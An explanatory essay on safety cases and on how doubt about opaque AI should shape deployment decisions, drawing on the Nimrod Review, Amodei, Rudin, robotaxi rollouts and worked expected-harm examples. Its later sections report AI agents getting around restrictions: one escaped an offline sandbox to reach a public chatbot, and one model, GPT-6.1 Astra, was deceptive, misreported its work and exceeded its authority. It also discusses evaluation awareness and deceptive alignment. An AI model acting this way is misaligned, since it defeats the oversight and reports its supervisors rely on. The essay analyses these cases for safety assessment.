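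The FAA was at an earlier stage when it published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which sets out principles and planned work but no certification requirements. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stops changing before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA plans to proceed incrementally, gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft products that contain machine learning.

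### The Nimrod Review

People preparing a formal safety case can still miss a deadly hazard. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most likely touched a hot air duct. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years, but they missed the danger.

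In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), his report on the accident, Charles Haddon-Cave called the production of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for thirty years. They had come to treat the safety case as a paperwork exercise to confirm this belief.

Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made the scale of this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports. Hiring a second organisation therefore helps only if its reviewers have the time, access and incentive to find faults.

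Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter, having people close to the aircraft write them, and renaming them "risk cases" to focus attention on danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. Another remedy is eliminative argumentation, which *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes as refuting every reason why the top claim could be false. Barrett and colleagues recommend including outsiders in the search for these reasons.

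These remedies counter the tendency to look only for supporting evidence, but a team can still list easy objections and overlook serious ones. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their plans for managing risks from their most capable models. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the research behind such proposals borrows the term from older industries without adopting enough of their methods.

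Feakins and colleagues want AI developers' safety arguments to cover their choices about training, their controls at release and what they do after release until they withdraw the model. They object most strongly to arguments that concentrate on the moment of release, as when a developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe to deploy. An aircraft maker's safety argument would cover the design decisions that reduced the chance of a crash, as well as the absence of crashes during tests.

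They also find that proposals treat hazards inconsistently. Some consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. But if a model has learned the wrong goal, the hazard exists before the damage reaches that threshold. A developer who records only catastrophic outcomes could miss smaller harms with the same cause.

They propose instead to remove each hazard where possible, reduce the risk from those that cannot be removed, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. For example, a developer may be unable to remove all information relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data. It could then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards and document the remaining risk. Their sample safety case applies this approach to weapons capabilities and to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears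 to share its developers' aims.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has the more basic objection that writing safety cases could distort researchers' judgement. He thinks they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues see this as a criticism of safety cases written as paperwork, since a proper one should gather evidence of risk throughout development. They are right about the purpose of a safety case, but the Nimrod Review shows that the problem Greenblatt describes can occur even in an industry with long experience of safety cases.

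A safety case that covers a system's whole life doesn't make each piece of evidence stronger. Feakins and colleagues cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against covert action as an example of risk reduction. A developer who used that result in a safety case would need to include evaluation awareness as a defeater, because the models sometimes recognised the tests.

Ibrahim Habli, one of the three critics, is also the first author of an alternative from the University of York, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a Balanced, Integrated and Grounded argument about the whole system. A balanced argument considers safety alongside issues such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument connects its technical and social parts, and a grounded one uses established safety practice suited to the setting and the level of risk.

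Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* lists the three earlier York methods that BIG combines: PRAISE for ethics, SACE for autonomous systems in complex environments and AMLAS for machine-learning components. For the delivery robot, AMLAS would cover the crossing network and its data, and SACE would cover the robot's behaviour on the street, including outside its approved conditions. The company would use PRAISE to examine who benefits from the service and who bears its risks, including the wheelchair user who is not a customer. The company would still need tests, or a reliable understanding of the network, to support the claim that the robot crosses safely.

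## How doubt about internal behaviour should change the decision

A completed safety case can still include a claim that depends on a network nobody fully understands, such as a claim about how the grocery robot behaves on unfamiliar streets. The approver then has to decide whether that doubt justifies refusing the system, adding a safeguard, running a longer trial or doing nothing.

### Amodei's argument from opacity

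The best-known argument that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes uses comes from Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025. It has four steps:

1. A few mistakes in a high-stakes setting could be very harmful, so the people who deploy a system there need to know the limits of what it might do.
2. Testing can't establish those limits.
3. Understanding the model's internal workings could establish them.
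4. Nobody has that understanding yet.

Amodei concluded that this is why companies don't use AI in many financial and safety-critical settings.

Companies have since deployed AI in several such settings. By May 2026, Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, 2026). Robotaxis are not a direct counterexample, because Amodei was writing about generative models, but language models have also planned drives for a Mars rover and drafted credit assessments at a bank. In both cases, people checked the model's work before it had any effect. These users did need limits, as Amodei said, but they limited the effects of the model's output rather than the output itself.

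Amodei had two reasons for distrusting tests. Developers learn that a jailbreak (an input that tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions) exists only when they find one, so a failed search doesn't show that there are none. And asking a model questions to find out whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist, in that the answer may tell you something but you can't rely on it. These are good reasons to distrust tests for the worst thing a model might do. They apply much less to tests of its ordinary error rate, which a firm can measure by counting mistakes on a few thousand invoices.

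The proofs about small collision-avoidance networks show that people can use knowledge of a model's internals to set strict limits on its errors. For large models, Amodei claimed only that better interpretability could greatly improve how well people can bound the possible errors. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A method that detects most problems still misses some, so it wouldn't provide a strict limit, though it could be useful in other ways. Amodei is right that people lack the necessary understanding, since researchers have explained only fragments of any large model.

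His argument is therefore strong only when nothing outside the model limits the harm. He was also more worried about future systems than current ones. He thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such autonomous systems work. It might be very hard to build outside limits that hold against such a system.

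### Simple models and unexplained medicines

Developers could avoid the problem by not using opaque models for serious decisions. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they should build models people can understand instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. An explanation that matches the original model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and nobody knows which cases those are.

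Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted re-arrest equally well. The length of the COMPAS form also makes errors likely. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one.

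In earlier work on failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Seeing how a model used the data helped much more, because it let her team correct errors in the data and abandon false assumptions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) generalises from this experience, rejecting black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and doubting that they ever are.

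This evidence is convincing for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as a bail hearing or a loan application. It is weaker for camera images, where Rudin acknowledged that deep learning performs much better, though she thought developers could build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. She also accepted that some field might need a complete black box, although she had never come across such a field. Her rule works best as a burden of proof on anyone who wants to use an opaque model. A lender should first have to show that a simple model is not good enough, which a robotaxi company could easily do.

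In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used examples from medicine to answer the demand for explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London argued that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand can lead to deaths. He would restrict each system to the task on which tests have shown it to be accurate, compare it with existing care and keep auditing it.

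Both sides can cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate model whose treatment of asthma they could see and correct. London replied that the prediction was right for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needed that care. He is right about the prediction, but a hospital that made this mistake might discover it only after sending asthma patients home. Someone reading a transparent model could have spotted the danger beforehand.

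The comparison with medicines also has limits because an agent, unlike a tablet, may change with every update after its trial and may recognise that it is being tested. London's approach is therefore better suited to a fixed program that advises a doctor than to an agent that acts alone. Similarly, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, discourages autonomous black boxes but not every medical AI that lacks an explanation.

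### Human operators are opaque too

Being unable to trace how an AI agent makes decisions should not by itself rule out deploying it. Nobody can trace the computation in the brain of a taxi driver, surgeon or pilot either, and people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards, but we still let them do these jobs.

However, people know a great deal about how other people fail. A British examiner can pass a seventeen-year-old after about forty minutes of driving because millions of earlier drivers have shown how people who drive well in the test usually drive afterwards. The examiner can assume that someone who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a dinosaur costume, but couldn't assume this about a neural network. Societies have also had a century to adapt to human weaknesses, with breath tests, rumble strips and limits on lorry drivers' hours.

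Machines can fail in unfamiliar ways. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle instinctively. Waymo said the problems were largely isolated. The incidents show that robotaxis fail differently from people, but a count without the number of trips can't show that they are worse.

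Machine failures are also more uniform than human ones. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) describes two Waymos that hit the same truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix. Two human drivers would be unlikely to misjudge the same truck in the same way, though people do share some weaknesses, such as tiredness at night.

We rely on people without fully understanding how they make decisions, which is a good argument against requiring that understanding of every decision-maker. But an agent needs much more testing than a new driver, because its assessors don't have a lifetime's experience of similar agents, as a driving examiner has of people.

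### An invented decision about a driving agent

Suppose a city's human taxi drivers cause 10 serious accidents per million trips. A company offers an agent that would cause 2 if it navigates by a sound internal map, but 200 if it relies on a brittle shortcut. The assessors are 95 per cent sure that the map is sound. If q is their belief in the shortcut, the expected number of accidents per million trips is

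$$2(1-q)+200q=2+198q$$

At q = 5 per cent, this is 11.9, so the agent is slightly worse than human drivers on average, even though it is probably five times safer. The two are equal when q is about 4 per cent.

The city could reduce the expected number in several ways.

| Choice | Belief in the shortcut | Expected serious accidents per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human drivers | – | 10 |
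| Deploy the agent now | 5% | 11.9 |
| Deploy after an inspection cuts the belief to 1% | 1% | 3.98 |
| Deploy with a safeguard that stops 90% of shortcut failures | 5% | 2.9 |
| Deploy after 10,000 trips without a serious accident | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| The same trial, with a tenth of the usual difficult trips | 4.1% | 10.2 |

The safeguard produces the lowest number even though it gives the assessors no information about the agent. Stopping only 19 per cent of the shortcut failures would be enough to match human drivers. But someone has to show that the safeguard stops failures of this kind, because a brake that stops the car for pedestrians may not stop it from turning the wrong way into a one-way street.

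The trial works because an agent with the shortcut has about a 14 per cent chance of completing 10,000 ordinary trips without a serious accident, compared with 98 per cent for an agent with a sound map. If the shortcut fails only at road closures and the trial includes none, both agents do equally well and the belief stays at 5 per cent. The taxi model that got lost after forced detours would have passed such a trial. Including a tenth of the usual closures is hardly better (see the last row).

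An average can also make the risk look more evenly spread than it is. Over 10 million trips a year without a safeguard, the agent will cause about 20 accidents if the map is sound and about 2,000 if it isn't, compared with 100 for human drivers. The expected total of 119 averages those two outcomes and won't occur in either case. The 5 per cent chance that the map is unsound is also a judgement. Assessors who think it could be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent get expected rates from 3.98 to 21.8 accidents per million trips. They should check whether their decision would change within that range. In this example it would, unless they add the safeguard.

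### What further inspection is worth

An inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Without more information, the city would keep its human drivers and have 10 accidents per million trips. A perfect inspection would let it use the agent if the map were sound and keep the human drivers if it weren't, for an average of

$$0.95\times2+0.05\times10=2.4$$

So no inspection can reduce the average by more than 7.6 accidents per million trips. An imperfect inspection that detects the shortcut 80 per cent of the time, with a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound agents, would bring the average down to about 4.7. That is most of the possible benefit, so meeting Anthropic's goal of detecting "most model problems" would be useful even though it would not set a strict limit. If the detection rate were only 25 per cent, the inspection would be worth almost nothing, because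 a clean result would leave the probability of the shortcut at 3.99 per cent, barely below break-even, and the average would be 9.9.

With the safeguard in place, the city expects 2.9 accidents, and a perfect inspection would reduce this to 2.4. Inspection can therefore prevent at most 0.5 expected accidents, compared with 7.6 without the safeguard, so knowledge of the agent's internals matters much less once something else limits the damage.

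More generally, the expected harm from a hidden fault is roughly

$$q\times K\times L$$

where q is the belief that the fault exists, K is the number of failures before someone stops the agent and L is the harm each failure causes. Inspection reduces q, monitoring reduces K and outside limits reduce L. Internal knowledge matters most when K and L can't be made small, or when ordinary testing can't reduce q.

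Suppose a payments agent can send at most £10,000 at a time, and the firm would notice a fault after three bad payments. If the firm believes there is a 5 per cent chance of a fault, its expected loss is £1,500, and an inspection that lowered that chance to 1 per cent would reduce the expected loss by £1,200. If the agent could instead move £200 million in a single irreversible transfer, the same inspection would reduce the expected loss by £8 million. Monitoring wouldn't help in the second case because the first failure would do all the damage.

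This is why internal knowledge is so valuable for rare, severe and irreversible harms, and for agents with no outer limit on what they can do. In new conditions, the old tests don't reduce q because they never triggered the fault. Adversaries create a similar problem, because a fraudster who knows about a weakness can leave it alone during a trial and exploit it later, when it will pay most. A deceptive agent could likewise behave well during the trial and misbehave afterwards, which is Amodei's strongest reason for wanting to inspect a model's internals.

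### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared policies that allow self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. In one comparison in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), if Americans could buy cars that were 10 per cent safer in 2020, and the cars improved to about 90 per cent safer by 2035, they would save 1.1 million lives by 2070. Waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect cars would save 580,000.

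Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted self-driving cars and how quickly the cars improved. In all 500, releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long term. It also saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to their report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

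These results assume that somebody knows the cars are 10 per cent safer, yet RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to find out. In the taxi example, the most likely outcome is a car that is 80 per cent safer than human drivers, but the expected accident rate is 19 per cent higher than theirs. Kalra thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because of the risk of a public backlash. RAND disclosed that her husband was then co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the report.

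The argument against delay is much stronger when a safeguard already makes the system safer than human drivers. Suppose a clean inspection would take a year, and the city's taxis make 10 million trips in that time. The city would have about 29 serious accidents that year if it deployed the agent with the safeguard, and 100 if it kept human drivers while it waited. After the inspection, the expected number with the agent and safeguard would fall from about 29 a year to about 22, so the city would need roughly ten years to make up for the 71 additional accidents during the wait. It would do better to deploy the agent with the safeguard and inspect it at the same time.

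Without the safeguard, the city should wait, because human drivers are safer than the uninspected agent even while the inspection is going on.

### A robotaxi launch in stages

Staged release lets an operator gather evidence while K is small. In the taxi example, the 10,000-trip trial would cause an expected 0.12 serious accidents, compared with 0.10 if people drove. The trial would greatly reduce doubt for a tiny extra risk, provided it includes difficult conditions and someone stops it when it goes wrong.

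Uber, the carmaker Lucid and Nuro are launching a robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area this way. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that the companies began testing with a person behind the wheel in December 2025 and received a permit for driverless testing in May 2026. On 24 November they announced that the cars were driving with nobody at the wheel in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees will ride next, and the companies hope to open the service to the public in the first three months of 2027.

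Nuro had also tested empty cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, where they met pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles that failed to give way, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026). Staging these events gives the engineers more examples than ordinary driving would in the same time. The fleet has more than 100 cars, and Uber expects at least 2,000 fully autonomous vehicles on its platform by the end of 2027. The public launch had been due in late 2026, but Nuro's chief operating officer said the company needed to refine the product and obtain its final permits. In Houston, the next market, the cars still have human operators.

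Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. It must also prepare a structured safety case and, for ordinary cars, cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to Automotive Fleet. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV can revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

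The mileage requirement is easy to meet. A hundred cars driving 100 miles a day would meet it in five days, and 50,000 miles without a failure show only that failures happen less than about once in 17,000 miles. On Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once in 5 million miles. The order of the stages does more for safety, because each stage removes a single protection or exposes a new group of people. Miles driven with an operator aboard reflect the performance of the car and operator together, so before the company can use them as evidence about a car without one, it has to count how often the operator intervened and ask what would have happened otherwise.

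The company should write a stopping rule for each stage before results arrive. In the taxi example, the trial should stop if there is one serious accident in the first 10,000 trips, because that would raise the estimated probability of the shortcut from 5 to 42 per cent and the expected rate of serious accidents to 85 per million trips. If the map were sound, this rule would have only a 2 per cent chance of stopping the trial unnecessarily.

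### Stopping Waymo on the freeways

A stop rule can also respond to warning signs before anyone is hurt. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars entered closed construction zones, and resumed them later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from 11 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

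Waymo said the construction-zone incident caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV was still right to ban the cars from freeways without waiting for one to hit a road worker. Waymo's strong crash record was little evidence of safety there, because it came from city streets and the failures were happening on freeways. The ban narrowed the operating domain but let the service continue on city streets. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, which made sense because the cars there could have the same fault.

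The conditions for restarting matter as much as the decision to stop. In May Waymo chose when to resume, and its fix proved inadequate. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that this time the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo could supply that evidence from tests alone, but an explanation of what caused the failures could show whether the tests cover every cause. Such an explanation would be more useful now that one repair has failed.

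Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, welcomed the DMV's firmness. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that he also told the New York Times that Waymo needs freeways to reach airports, which are a large part of its potential business. Such commercial pressure gives an operator a reason to restart too soon, so it helps if someone else decides when to restart.

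Stopping an agent also takes time. During a training run on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An agent can do a lot in that time, so a stop rule for a fast agent needs an automatic shutoff as well as an alert.

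### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one in that incident. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

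OpenAI based this decision on behaviour it had observed and did not need to know what caused it. Evaluation awareness makes a good test result less reassuring. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss a bad result, though a model might misbehave in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

The two faults are especially serious because they weaken the protections that would make other faults tolerable. An agent that exceeds its authority may get past the limits that keep L small. If it also misreports what it did, its supervisors will take longer to notice and K will grow. A company that planned to rely on permissions and human review instead of understanding the model's internal behaviour would have particular reason to refuse a model with these faults.

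The model had improved in other ways, and Mint reports that it was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. If a coding agent met a locked database, for example, giving up would leave the job unfinished, but persisting might mean finding a way around the lock.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It also reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's original report did not name. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI set its safety limits before seeing the results.

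Waiting probably did the public less harm here than in RAND's scenarios. When a city delays safer robotaxis, people continue to die in crashes the robotaxis might have prevented. OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement the new model would have brought.
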